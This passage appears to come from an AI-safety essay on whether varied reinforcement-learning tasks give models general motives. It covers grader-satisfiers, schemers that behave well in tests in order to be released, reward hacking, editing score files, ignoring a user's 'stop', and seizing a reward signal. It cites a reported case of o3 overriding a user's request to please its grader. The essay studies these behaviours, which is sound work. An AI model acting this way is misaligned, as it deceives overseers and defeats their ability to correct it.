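### What recurs from prompt to prompt

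The training tasks in *DeepSeek-V3.2* vary widely. Besides the software repairs, they include about 50,000 search tasks, 5,900 problems to solve by running code, and 4,417 tasks in 1,827 artificial environments. One of these is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction, with a spending limit for the second day's meals that depends on the price of the hotel. A preference for cheap restaurants would be useless in a software repair, so premise 2 is right about particular outcomes.

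Other requirements hardly vary between tasks. In both the trip and the repair, the model must produce a finished answer before the episode ends, and a program must accept it. DeepSeek adds a penalty for length and a reward for keeping to one language in all its reasoning and agent tasks. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of training methods, lists rewards for format and length among the widely used rules. These rules stay the same from task to task, but a model that never mixes Chinese with English has a habit of style, which is hardly a drive, since there is nothing the model seeks.

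DeepSeek's artificial tasks come with their own tools, such as a function that lists the hotels in a city, and the developers designed the tasks so that they can be solved only with those tools. A model that lost its tools would score zero. But training would reward protecting them only in episodes where access is at risk and the model can do something about it. If no tool ever fails or disappears during training, a model that would protect its tools gets the same score as one that would not, so training rewards using tools but not protecting them.

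Pleasing a judge recurs in tasks that no program can check. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combine changing and unchanging criteria in one formula. For each prompt they prepare a rubric and, where possible, small programs that check explicit requirements such as a word limit. A response then gets a rubric score $s_r$, a score $s_c$ from the programs, and a global score $s_g$ for overall quality, each between 0 and 1:

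$$R(x,y)=\frac{s_r+s_c+\alpha\,s_g}{2+\alpha}$$

Each prompt gets its own rubric and programs, while the global score uses nothing specific to the prompt except the prompt itself. With $\alpha=1$, a response that scores 0.6 on its rubric, 1 on the programs and 0.9 overall gets a reward of 0.83. The global score then has a third of the weight, or half if the prompt has no requirement that a program can check. Weng and colleagues reduce $\alpha$ during training, so this share shrinks. However, the language model that gives the global score also applies the rubrics, so any bias it has toward a certain tone or layout could also affect the part of the reward that is meant to vary by prompt.

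Such tastes can have large effects. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines a model trained on rubrics. A judge model chose its answers to research questions in 262 of 300 paired comparisons, and the answers covered more of the relevant points. But at most 1 percent of the chosen answers passed a check for redundancy, compared with 35 to 42 percent for the model before training. A second judge model did not rate the added completeness as worth the length. Although every question had its own rubric, the model learned the same habit of including more material for all of them.

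A different reward can produce the opposite habit. In early runs for *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), a small model earned reward only for keeping to supported facts. Within a few steps its answers became much shorter, because saying less was the safest way to avoid an unsupported sentence. The developers then added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. No prompt asks for either habit, but the grading rewarded each of them across prompts.

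A defender of the original argument can accept all this and still object that "pass the check" is not one aim, because what passes differs with every task. The phrase may only name whatever earns reward, as "fitness" names whatever selection spreads. This objection holds if the policy has no concept of a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a policy as reward-seeking only if it represents its grader. Unlike a moth, which cannot act on a belief about its fitness, a language model has read a great deal about how developers train and score language models.

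### Four policies with the same score

A training set might contain software repairs, summaries with a word limit, and trip plans. If the grader always rewards what the instruction asks for, every task is possible, and nobody interrupts, at least four kinds of policy could get a perfect score.

An instruction-follower repairs the program because the user asked for it. A task-finisher takes the job from the prompt and then works to finish it, whatever the user wants later. A grader-satisfier repairs the program because it believes that working code will score well. The fourth policy is a bundle of task-specific habits with no general aim connecting them. Error messages set off one routine, and requests for summaries set off another. Mallen and Shlegeris consider such bundles quite plausible, because developers may use only a few kinds of reward function, and one motive for each kind would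 be enough.

All four policies write the same patch and get the same score. Because the scores are equal, GRPO leaves the weights unchanged, so further training on these tasks, or on more of the same kind, cannot replace one policy with another. The policies behave differently only in situations that the training set left out.

| Situation | Instruction-follower | Task-finisher | Grader-satisfier | Bundle of habits |
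|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader and instruction conflict | Follows the instruction and accepts a lower score | Completes the job as described, but drops side conditions that get in the way | Does what it believes the grader rewards | Does what earned reward on the most similar training tasks |
| The task is impossible | Reports that it cannot be done | Keeps trying, or settles for something close to completion | Submits whatever seems most likely to pass | Runs the usual routine and submits the result |
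| The user says stop | Stops | Delays, or carries on until the job is done | Stops only if it expects stopping to score at least as well | Stops if training included similar messages, and otherwise continues the routine |
| The task is replaced midway | Switches to the new task | Tries to finish the old task first | Works on whichever task it expects the grader to score | Switches if the new request sets off another routine |
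| There is no task | Waits, or asks what the user wants | Waits, or looks for something to finish | Unclear: may look for signs of a grader, or act as if one were present | Responds to whatever cues the context contains, with no common direction |

An example from Højmark and colleagues fits the first row. A user asks for an odd number, but the prompt also contains technical data showing that the grader rewards even ones. An instruction-follower gives an odd number and a grader-satisfier gives an even one. In a transcript they chose as an illustration, a version of OpenAI's o3 model from late in training disregarded the user's request in order to satisfy the grader. A task-finisher would also give an odd number, since that is the job as described. It would differ from the instruction-follower if the user had added a condition that made the job harder, such as leaving a certain file alone.

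The task-finisher's column also depends on its exact aim. If it aims to complete this particular job, it will resist a replacement but have nothing to do when there is no job. If it aims to complete whatever job is current, a new request replaces the old one, and the policy is hard to tell from an instruction-follower. Only a third version, which aims to complete tasks in general, would act without instruction, as a drive must, and it might go looking for work.

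It is hard to say what a grader-satisfier would do without a grader. Højmark and colleagues say the approval it was tracking is then undefined. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) also finds the case ambiguous, but suggests that such a model may well behave as though it were still in training, since it cannot rule that out. The essay divides this column further. One policy might seek a high reward for the whole episode, and another might seek only the rewards that follow its present action. The two act alike when the only reward comes at the end, as is usual for language models. A third might aim above all to stay in use, even if that meant giving up reward. Developers could try to expose the first policy by truthfully offering it control over its own reward, but the third would decline so as to avoid discovery.

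The model's beliefs about the grader complicate every row. A grader-satisfier that recognises an experiment may side with the user because it expects the experimenters to score that choice well, and Højmark and colleagues quote a model reasoning this way. An odd number is therefore weak evidence of instruction-following unless we know what the model believed about the grader. Impossible tasks are similarly ambiguous, because a grader-satisfier will also report failure if it believes that honest reports earn credit.

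The same model may also belong in different columns at different times. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given kind of input, and suggest that a model might do what satisfies users in ordinary conversation but reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training. A model that ignores "stop" halfway through a software repair might stop at once when a user interrupts it while it is writing a poem.

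## What it means for a system to be goal-agnostic

People often call a system goal-agnostic if all its aims come from its prompt. In *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?*, the pseudonymous forum author porby (2023) sets two stricter conditions. First, a random sample of the system's behaviour must have a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimiser that resists correction. Negligible here means something like the chance of guessing a passage of text from its hash, a short code that reveals almost nothing about the passage. Second, the system must have no unconditional preferences about the outside world, meaning preferences it holds whatever its input.

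Porby explicitly rules out reading the definition as a description of an optimiser whose goal the user can swap. The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the output and $w$ the state of the world that follows.

| System | How it ranks possible outputs |
|---|---|
| Optimiser with a fixed goal | $\mathbb{E}[\varphi(w)\mid x,y]$ |
| Optimiser with a swappable goal | $\mathbb{E}[\varphi_x(w)\mid x,y]$ |
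| Goal-agnostic system | $u(x,y)$ |

Both optimisers choose outputs for their effects on the world, as scored by $\varphi$. The fixed one uses the same $\varphi$ for every input, whereas the swappable one gets its $\varphi$ from the input. The goal-agnostic system applies a standard to the output itself, such as how well it continues the text so far. It has complete control over its output, so it doesn't need to secure anything in the outside world to meet that standard.

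If the input asks for a full warehouse, the swappable optimiser has a reason to stop anyone from changing the request, because a new request might leave the warehouse emptier. A goal-agnostic text predictor given the same input writes whatever would plausibly come next, perhaps a stocking plan. The argument that changing rewards prevent stable drives shows at most that training produces policies that take their objective from the prompt. The swappable optimiser is such a policy, so even if the argument succeeds, it does not establish goal-agnosticism in porby's sense.

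The condition on random samples addresses a different danger, which porby illustrates with two imaginary machines. InertBot does nothing, and DevilBot produces whatever output leads to the worst outcome. A system that switches between them has no unconditional preferences, since what it seeks depends on the switch, but turning it on might activate DevilBot, which probably wouldn't let anyone flip the switch back. A language model's prompt works like a switch with an enormous number of positions. In porby's illustration there are $10^{500}$ positions and only one is DevilBot, so nobody would land on it by accident, though someone could still look for it on purpose.

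### The model and the character it produces

A goal-agnostic model can win at chess. If a text predictor is given the record of a game between two grandmasters, the most likely next move is a strong one. A model that keeps predicting such moves will beat most people and appear to want to win. porby distinguishes the model from the simulacrum, the character it produces. The character playing White can have preferences about the board, but the model only continues the record, and it would continue a recipe or a game between beginners in the same way.

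This separation matters because a model without goals can behave differently from a system with one. porby contrasts the predictor with a machine of unlimited computing power that searches for whatever actions minimise its chance of losing to a human, regardless of anything else. Both would win the game. But the machine's search could also find actions away from the board, such as disabling the opponent, whereas records of chess games contain hardly any such actions.

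Whether a model is goal-agnostic depends on what it learned to predict. porby concedes that a perfect predictor of one particular human would not be goal-agnostic, since it would have that person's preferences under every input. Chatbots are somewhere in between. Developers train them to play a helpful assistant, and porby suspects that this builds some of the assistant's values into the weights, so the model has them without a prompt. But an unusual prompt can still make the model drop the character, so these values depend partly on the prompt.

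### Why prediction should produce the property

porby expects goal-agnosticism to come from learning to predict many different things. Suppose the training text contains records of chess and of antichess, a variant in which players try to lose their pieces. If a preference for losing pieces leaks into ordinary chess, the model predicts the wrong move, and the update weakens the leak. In an antichess record the same preference predicts correctly, and the update strengthens it there. The preference thus becomes conditional on the game. With every other game added, and players of every skill, and then recipes, computer logs and programs, hardly any preference about the world could help with all of them.

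Supporters of the original argument expect changing rewards to cancel out preferences in the same way, and their reasoning has the same gap. The aim of predicting well would serve a predictor on every text, and a model with that aim might try to make the text more predictable. porby therefore needs a further reason to exclude this aim, and points to how closely predictive training controls each step. Training scores each word separately, and the rest of the training text is already written, so the model's predictions cannot change it.

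For example, suppose a passage continues with "red" or "blue" equally often. After "red" the next word is always the same, while after "blue" it is one of four equally likely words. The penalty for each word is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that gives "red" and "blue" even odds has an average penalty of 0.69 on that word. A model that puts 90 percent on "red", as if to steer the passage toward the easier ending, has an average penalty of 1.20, and its penalty on the following word is no lower because its prediction does not change the text.

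Suppose instead that the model writes the first word itself and earns a point at the end if it guesses the second correctly. Writing "red" earns the point every time, and writing "blue" earns it one time in four, so training now favours steering towards "red". Reinforcement learning on whole episodes is similar. If a coding model's only score is a 1 or a 0 after hours of work, nothing penalises an early step that has no merit of its own but helps raise the final score.

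porby makes a related point with a simulated walker that gets 100 points if it ever passes a certain marker and nothing otherwise. It might flop along like a fish, or exploit a software bug that launches it sideways at seven times the speed of sound. Scoring every movement for its likeness to human walking would exclude nearly all of that.

In 2023 porby judged that the training behind GPT-4 and Claude 2 departed only slightly from the ideal, and named heavy reinforcement learning on distant, sparse rewards as one way to lose goal agnosticism. porby suspected that such training would make models useless before it made them dangerous. Liu and colleagues' coding models improved greatly when trained on this kind of reward, which is evidence against the prediction of uselessness.

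Training on varied tasks with sparse rewards therefore keeps only part of what makes prediction safe in porby's account. It keeps the variety but lacks the step-by-step scores that might have penalised an aim common to all the tasks.

### Whether a finished task is a state of the world

Finishing the task and satisfying the grader both increase reward on nearly every training prompt. Whether they count as unconditional preferences about the world depends on how we interpret them.

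A policy that pursues only the goal specified in the current prompt has conditional preferences, since no single outcome ranks highest under every prompt. It may still be an optimiser whose goal changes with the prompt.

Another policy might prefer worlds with more finished tasks. Its $\varphi(w)$ is the number of finished tasks for every prompt. Suppose a user asks for one hard repair that will take all day, and the policy could instead finish twenty trivial jobs in the same software in that time. A policy with conditional aims does the repair, but the policy that counts finished tasks has a reason to do the twenty jobs instead. It also has a reason to oppose a user who withdraws a nearly complete task.

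"The grader approves" also has two readings. A policy could use approval as a standard and choose the answer that the grader would rate highest. That rating is a property of the answer given the prompt, so this reading fits the form $u(x,y)$ even if no grader ever reads the answer. Alternatively, the policy could aim to bring about the approval, which is an event in a computer. Both policies give the same answers until they can edit the file that stores the score. Editing the file does not improve the answer, so only a policy that aims to bring about the approval has a reason to do it. For that policy, the edit works as well as a correct answer and may be much easier.

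porby accepts that a preference can survive broad training if everything in the training shares it. A model that learned to predict all humans and nothing else might keep whatever values every human has, and porby says that it would not strictly be goal-agnostic. By the same reasoning, a policy that wanted high scores to happen under every prompt would fail the definition, even though each prompt describes a different job.

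### Wanting and success at long tasks

Even conditional aims can make a system persistent. In an online exchange in 2023, Nate Soares argued that an AI system's success at long tasks and its wanting things are more or less the same fact. In the behavioural sense he meant, a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. Soares used an example he credited to Yudkowsky: people might begin to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. Long projects in the real world run into constant surprises, and a system that drifted to a new target after each one would never finish. Soares also claimed, with less argument as he admitted, that the target need not be the one the developers trained for.

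Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models on human preferences, replied that this overstated the connection. A model may give good advice on achieving one goal, and adapt it when obstacles appear, but do just as well when the next prompt sets a different goal. In that case, whoever writes the prompt controls what the model wants. Arguments that AI is dangerous depend on wants that people cannot control or test for, and skill at long tasks does not imply such wants. Christiano did expect more capable systems to want things, but for a reason closer to the critics' view of constant aims. He thought a system that gets high reward in many different contexts is particularly likely to want reward, or something that consistently accompanies it.

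Soares keeps the request fixed and varies the obstacles, while Christiano varies the request. A system still pursuing its old task would treat the message "stop" as another obstacle, as Soares warned, while a system that takes its aims from the latest prompt would treat it as a new request.

Soares was writing when models did poorly at long tasks. Models can now spend hours repairing software and work around failures, so they want things in his sense, at least during the task. This confirms part of what he said but does not answer Christiano, because a drive would also have to outlast the request.

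One of the other participants defended Soares, arguing that a want is still a want when people can see and redirect it. On this view, people should settle whether long tasks bring wants before debating who controls them. Another objected that a chess program plans many moves ahead but does nothing to stop someone from tipping over the board.

In another reply, a participant distinguished a model from an agent, which is a model together with the software that calls it repeatedly. People write the agent's standing instructions and design the loop that calls the model. An agent could therefore pursue a distant goal even if its model only ever judged the next step, much as a short-sighted employee can serve a manager's long-term plan. The participant expected this to stop being reassuring if reinforcement learning came to supply most of an agent's ability.

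The model alone may therefore have no preferences about the world, even while the agent as a whole pursues one goal for weeks. If the goal exists only in the agent's instructions and saved notes, deleting it from both stops the agent from pursuing it.

### What agents do without a task

If a model's aims all come from its prompt, a model given no task should have no aims. In porby's terms, starting up a goal-agnostic system gives it no default reason to act on the world. Researchers have tested something close to this with prompts that contain no task.

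In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six leading models of the time in a loop that fed each model's last message back to it. The models could store notes and write to a human operator, but not run code. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. In seven of the 18 runs, the model set itself a project. For example, OpenAI's o3 began one run by studying ant colonies and invented a search algorithm in which "negative pheromones" mark bad routes. It wrote a program to test the idea and, unable to run it, read through it for bugs. In four runs the model experimented on itself, as when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted its own next action and got it wrong. In the other seven, the model philosophised about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 set themselves projects in every run, while Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised in all three of its runs.

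Szeider suggests that the projects reflect a trained bias toward completing tasks. Since the models all received the same prompt, the differences between them probably come largely from their weights. But the prompt also described the agent as designed for continuous exploration and told it to choose proactively what to explore, so the agent was instructed to be active. The low randomness settings may also have made repeated runs more alike, although Grok 4 fell into a different pattern each time even with randomness set to zero. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running beyond its session, which is some evidence against a strong drive for either.

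Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, found much less activity. They gave ten models folders of invented public-service records, such as a hospital's staffing tables or proposals for a city budget. Most of the models were small or much weaker than the strongest models. The folders contained unfinished work, including reviews awaiting a decision. One prompt was "Do what you want," another told the model to explore and decide what to do, and a third told it that it had no assigned task.

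The models read the records in 97 percent of these 1,800 runs. But in 80 percent they wrote no file and continued until they reached the turn or time limit, often rereading the same files. They produced a file or set themselves a task in only 19 percent, compared with 86 percent when the prompt asked for a short summary. In 32 percent of the open-ended runs, the models stated that they needed an instruction. They had no way to ask for one, so in ordinary use they might have asked the user what to do in some of the runs where they wrote no file.

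A general drive to finish tasks should have led the models to work on the unfinished ones in these folders. Kozachek and Srivastava report that nine of the models mentioned unfinished work in 72 percent of open-ended runs but worked on it in only 4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more capable model, worked on it in 87 percent of its runs when the prompt was "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." But that prompt is close to a request, so a model that simply follows instructions would do the same.

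The older Claude Sonnet 4 was busy in all three of Szeider's runs but produced something in only 32 percent of its open-ended runs for Kozachek and Srivastava. The two experiments used different tools as well as different prompts, but the same weights evidently allow either behaviour. A prompt can also cause idleness. *OpenLife* (2026), a project on self-directed agents, started from software whose default prompt stated that the agent had no independent goals and must not seek resources or power. Its agents also tended to stay silent when idle, and the researchers later removed the instructions against autonomy.

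In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, more to do. They left 13 separate agents on simulated islands for 30 hours each, with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The islands reset every hour, but the agents kept their notes. The agents climbed hills, built towers and invented games such as bowling with the rock. They set their own goals but were not strongly attached to them. One accidentally threw the ring into the sea, then built a heart out of cubes as a memorial to it. Another cancelled its own juggling record after realising that the catches had not been genuine, and tried again under stricter rules. Sometimes an agent answered the automatic request to continue with a single full stop and did nothing.

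A file in the workspace described these agents as curious and easily bored, so the main runs do not separate the effect of the weights from that of the prompt. The weights made some difference, because models with the same file behaved differently. Over the first ten hours, a judge model gave Opus 4.7 a total playfulness score about five times that of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

One agent came closer to having a lasting aim than that description suggests. In each of 25 consecutive sessions, it used cubes to draw a figure on the ground, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat. At the start of a session, it read its list of earlier figures and chose one that was missing, so its notes may have sustained the habit. The agents' skills certainly depended on their notes. When Cloos and colleagues erased a technique for making extra cubes from another agent's files, the number of towers it built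 in an hour fell from six to two on average. Erasing the list of figures would test whether the weights also contributed to the drawing habit.

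## Whether varied tasks favour one general motive

According to premise 3, stable drives form only where the rewarded objective is constant, because opposing updates otherwise cancel out any fixed preference. That is plausible for a preference for short code, but less so for a motive that leads to high scores on every task, because no update opposes it. Variety might even help such a motive, since every task would strengthen it, whereas only software repairs would strengthen a habit that suits nothing else.

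### How a motive gains influence

Mallen and Shlegeris develop this idea in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They start from cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a model that make certain actions more likely in certain contexts. In the researcher Alex Turner's robot example, the routine for grabbing rubbish is one such pattern. Its influence is how much the robot's actions would change without it. If the robot grabs a nearby can 90 percent of the time with the pattern and 20 percent of the time without it, the pattern has a lot of influence in that situation. When grabbing the can earns reward, the pattern's influence grows.

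Some patterns are motives, which aim at a result. To predict which motives gain influence, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a diagram of causes and effects for a coding agent. Its reward is the number of tests that its program passes plus a score from a reward model. The diagram traces the following steps:

1. The motive affects the code that the agent writes.
2. The code passes some tests and gets a score from the reward model.
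3. The tests and the score add up to the reward.
4. Training uses the reward to strengthen or weaken the motive, which determines how much influence it has after the developers release the agent.
5. The released agent's actions have further effects on the world.

An agent that wants to pass tests does well because passing them causes reward. But some tests contain mistakes, and an agent that wanted to pass only the correct ones would miss some reward. It would get more if it also wanted to pass the faulty tests and please the reward model.

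Whether training strengthens a motive also depends on what the agent is able to do. Suppose the computer copies each reward into a log file that training never reads, and the agent wants the number in that file to be high. If it cannot edit the file, it has to write good code to raise the number, and training strengthens the motive. If it can edit the file, it may do that instead, which does not improve its real reward, so training does not strengthen the motive.

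### Three families of well-rewarded motives

Three kinds of motive can lead to full reward in this example. The first kind is aimed at reward itself or something close to it in the diagram. It includes reward-seeking and related motives, such as a motive to remain influential after training.

Agents in another family want something that happens only after release. For example, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run has a reason to score well in training, because it can make them only if it is released. Mallen and Shlegeris call such agents schemers.

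The third family consists of kludges, which are bundles of narrower motives that together produce the best-scoring behaviour. A kludge might combine a wish to pass tests with a wish to please the reward model and a rule about closing brackets. Some of its parts may matter only in a particular context. A motive to pass faulty tests, for example, has no effect when a task's tests are all correct.

Varied tasks mainly work against kludges. When training introduces a new kind of task, a kludge may contain no motive that suits it. If the agent still knows what would score well, the attempts in which it acts on that knowledge get more reward, and training strengthens the general motive behind them. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to pretraining, in which a model learns both the wording of a passage and general regularities of language. The regularities also help with many other passages, so training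 strengthens them more. This pressure on kludges is weaker if developers use only a few kinds of grader.

The motive that developers intend, usually following instructions, belongs to none of the three families when the grader is flawed. If a program faces ten tests and one of them contradicts the user's request, an agent that follows instructions passes nine, while an agent that pursues the score passes ten. In a group of eight attempts, four of each kind, the average score is 9.5. GRPO divides each attempt's difference from that average by the group's spread, which gives the higher-scoring attempts an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Training then makes the attempts that followed the user's instructions less likely.

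Mallen and Shlegeris leave open the possibility that the intended motive survives. A weak extra motive might govern behaviour on the faulty tests while instruction-following governs everything else. Training also ends long before behaviour is perfect, so a motive that earns slightly less than the maximum reward can persist. Training might also change the agent's beliefs instead of its motives. If an obedient agent loses reward for refusing to write the expected result directly into the program, known as hard-coding, it might come to believe that its developers want hard-coding. It would stop once they convinced it otherwise, whereas a reward-seeker would stop only if hard-coding no longer earned reward.

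Developers also test their models and retrain those that behave badly, which puts an open reward-seeker at a disadvantage. But a schemer that wants to be released has a reason to behave well in such tests.

### Why the starting point matters

Since several motives can earn full reward, the reward alone does not determine which one a model acquires. A simple equation helps to explain what else matters. Suppose a model acts on motive $i$ in a share $w_i$ of its attempts, and that these attempts earn an average reward of $r_i$. The shares depend on adjustable numbers $\eta_i$ through $w_i = e^{\eta_i}/\sum_j e^{\eta_j}$. If training follows the gradient of the overall average reward $\bar R = \sum_i w_i r_i$, then

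$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar R)$$

The bracket is the motive's advantage over the average. The factor $w_i$ appears because a motive gets credit only for attempts in which the model acts on it. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove that any motive that earns less reward than the best one eventually loses its whole share. They also prove that if several motives tie for the best reward, those that start out more common increase their lead over the others. For example, suppose two motives start with shares of 10 and 5 percent and always succeed, while all other attempts fail. The more common motive is reinforced twice as strongly, so its lead grows until the failures have disappeared. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a similar equation, modelled on natural selection, for GRPO training with an unreliable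 grader.

Geodesic, an AI safety research group, used the same kind of model to compare honest work with reward hacking. In its example, honest attempts succeed 80 percent of the time and hacks always succeed. If a model starts with 10 percent honest attempts, 1 percent hacks and the rest failures, the average reward is 0.09. The push toward honest work is 0.071 and the push toward hacking is 0.009, so honest work grows about eight times as fast at first. But as the average approaches 0.8, honest work no longer earns more than the average, while hacking still earns 0.2 more. Hacking therefore comes to dominate if training continues long enough. In simulations with small batches of attempts, a few lucky early hacks could also send a run toward hacking much sooner.

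Barzdukas and colleagues demonstrated this kind of selection in a language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,500 example answers to play two characters on multiple-choice questions labelled A or B. "Alice" answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, and "Bob" did the opposite. The model then played each character about half the time. Next, the researchers ran reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. After that, the model played Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent under label A and fell from 40 percent to zero under label B, although the questions were the same.

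They also built a version with six labels. Training on three of them made the model refuse under the other three, so success on several kinds of task did not carry over to the rest. The researchers had deliberately tied correct answers under some labels to refusals under others, so we cannot infer from the experiment how often ordinary training does anything similar. The experiment does show that reinforcement learning can select a disposition already in the model, and that this can change behaviour on prompts for which training gave no reward.

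### A toy model of diversity

None of this addresses the number of different tasks. A 2026 essay, *Physics of RL*, does so with a mathematical model. It divides a model's attempts into those in which it reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning, and those in which it does not. In a given environment, meaning a set of tasks with its own grader, let $p$ be the share of reward-seeking attempts. Let $a$ be the average reward of those attempts and $b$ the average reward of the others. The expected reward is then

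$$J = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

The essay calls $a$ the reward-seeking skill and $b$ the local skill, because $b$ consists of habits that suit one environment and may be useless in another. The difference $a-b$ is the skill gap. All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, and each is a logistic function of an underlying number: $p=\sigma(z)$, $a=\sigma(x)$ and $b=\sigma(y)$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. In a single environment, gradient ascent on $J$ gives

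$$\begin{aligned}
\dot z &= \alpha_z\,p(1-p)(a-b)\\
\dot x &= \alpha_x\,p\,a(1-a)\\
\dot y &= \alpha_y\,(1-p)\,b(1-b)
\end{aligned}$$

A dot stands for the rate of change during training. The factors $\alpha$ are learnabilities, which set how fast each quantity can change. In the top equation, reward-seeking becomes more common as long as it gets more reward than the alternative. In the other two, each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, and the improvement slows as the skill nears perfection.

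Either skill can in principle reach a perfect score, so the outcome depends on how much each earns at the start and how fast it improves. Reward-seeking can become dominant in one environment if it earns more at the start and the local skill improves too slowly to catch up, or if the two start level and skill at reward-seeking improves faster.

Transfer is what makes the number of environments matter. An update in one environment may change the model's behaviour in another by some fraction $c$ of the original amount. With $N$ similar environments, the learnability of the reward-seeking habit is in effect

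$$\alpha_z^{\text{eff}} = \alpha_z\,[\,1+(N-1)\,c_z\,]$$

and the same formula applies to the two skills, each with its own $c$. If $c_z$ is 0.5, for instance, then 11 environments multiply the learnability by six. Adding environments therefore speeds up most whatever transfers best. The essay concludes that if reward-seeking has a positive skill gap and transfers well, while local skills hardly transfer, enough environments will make it dominant even if it was very rare to begin with.

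The following simplified case leaves out much of the model but keeps this mechanism. The odds of a reward-seeking attempt start at 1 to 1,000. Reward-seeking attempts succeed 70 percent of the time and the others 50 percent, until the local skill catches up after 100 units of training time and the gap closes for good. The habit transfers completely and the local skills do not transfer at all. With $\alpha_z=1$, the odds $o=p/(1-p)$ obey

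$$o-\frac{1}{o}+2\ln o \;=\; -1013.8 + 0.2\,N\,t$$

where −1013.8 is the value of the left side at the start. After 100 units of time, the odds are as follows.

| Environments | Amount added to the right side | Final odds of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 to 980 |
| 10 | 200 | 1 to 800 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 970 to 1 |

Ten environments barely change the odds, but a hundred reverse them. The change is abrupt because a rare habit appears in few attempts and so gets little credit, but gets more as it becomes more frequent. The odds reach 1 to 1 at about 51 environments, or at about 501 if they start at 1 to 10,000. A habit ten times rarer therefore needs about ten times as many environments, which plots as a straight line on logarithmic scales. The essay's fuller simulations, with up to 10,000 environments that differed in their starting odds and skills, also produced roughly straight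 lines.

The result depends heavily on how much learning transfers between environments. If each update carried over at only a tenth of its strength, 100 environments would have the effect of about 11, and the final odds would be 1 to 780. If local skills transferred as completely as the habit does, the other attempts would catch up 100 times sooner. The final odds would then be 1 to 980 for any number of environments.

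*Physics of RL* presents these predictions as hypotheses and proposes experiments to test them. Researchers could train copies of a model on different numbers of environments and compare how much they seek reward. They could measure this with, for example, OpenAI's method of teaching two copies of a model opposite facts about what a grader prefers.

### Objections to the toy model

Turner argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computation earned it. If so, a model need not have any concept of reward. *Physics of RL* accepts this and notes that, in the extreme case, a model could memorise a good action for every training environment. Reward-seeking can grow only if the model already seeks reward on some attempts and those attempts do better. The starting odds are therefore crucial, because if $p$ is zero, the top equation keeps it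 there however many environments the developers add.

The starting odds come mostly from earlier training. Mallen and Shlegeris observe that pretraining still strongly affects how models behave after reinforcement learning. They think many models finish training without some profitable hacks because the models never tried them. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, for example, researchers tried many variations of reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable graders, and the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless a prompt told them to look for hacks. More capable models are better at finding exploits and know more about how graders work, so this protection may weaken.

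An early setback can also prevent a model from learning a strategy. The model might try a clumsy hack, lose reward several times, and never discover the subtle version that would have worked. Mallen and Shlegeris concede that if the outcome of training often depends on early events in this way, their diagram will predict motives poorly.

Some general skills have nothing to do with reward. A commenter on the essay gave the example of arithmetic, and another participant agreed that most of the abstract reasoning developers hope for is probably of this kind. This is a serious problem for the prediction, because in the simplified case diversity had no effect once the skills of the other attempts transferred equally well. Planning and checking one's work are useful in nearly every environment. Diversity favours general abilities and motives over narrow ones, but a general motive could just as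 well be careful work or following instructions.

Varied training can also teach a model to choose between strategies. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had learned both forward and backward reasoning from examples was trained with reinforcement learning on a mixture of two types of problem. It quickly learned to use forward reasoning on one type and backward reasoning on the other. Neither strategy took over, which is closer to what the original argument predicts. But each strategy suited only one type, and a motive that was rewarded on both would not have faced the same pressure.

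The toy model also has no penalty term. Another commenter pointed out that penalties could push the result either way. If every environment requires its own heavily penalised skill, a single motive that works everywhere incurs a smaller penalty and should become dominant even if it is unlikely at the start. But a reward-seeker that works out what the tests check still has to repair the program. If reward-seeking only adds a layer of reasoning to the local skill, training should favour the skill alone. Suppose this reasoning raises the average reward by 0.02 but incurs a length penalty of 0.03. The skill gap is then −0.01, and adding environments makes reward-seeking disappear faster. *Physics of RL* sets such penalties aside.

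In the comments on the essay, its author said the intended contrast was between taking actions that lead to high reward and thinking about the grading process in order to score well. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that this blurs two distinctions: whether the model plans ahead, and whether it treats the grading process as something in the world that it can change or acts as though grading were fixed. He used the example of an agent rewarded according to its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps to show how different the four combinations look.

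| | Treats grading as changeable | Treats grading as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Plans ahead** | Bides its time, then seizes control of its reward signal | Bides its time, then forces the user to exercise constantly |
| **Does not plan ahead** | Alters its reward by chance, gets reinforced and does it more | Pressures the user by chance, gets reinforced and does it more |

Reward-seeking in the author's sense can also be harmless. A coding agent might think "the tests probably include an empty list" and then handle empty lists correctly, as any good programmer would. Even if varied tasks make such thoughts common, we would need further evidence to conclude that the agent wants to control its score.

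Premise 3 is still too strong. In the selection equation, a motive can grow even when the tasks vary, if it increases reward on most of them. The equation does not identify which motive will grow, and developers may be able to influence this.

### Changing the prompt instead of the reward

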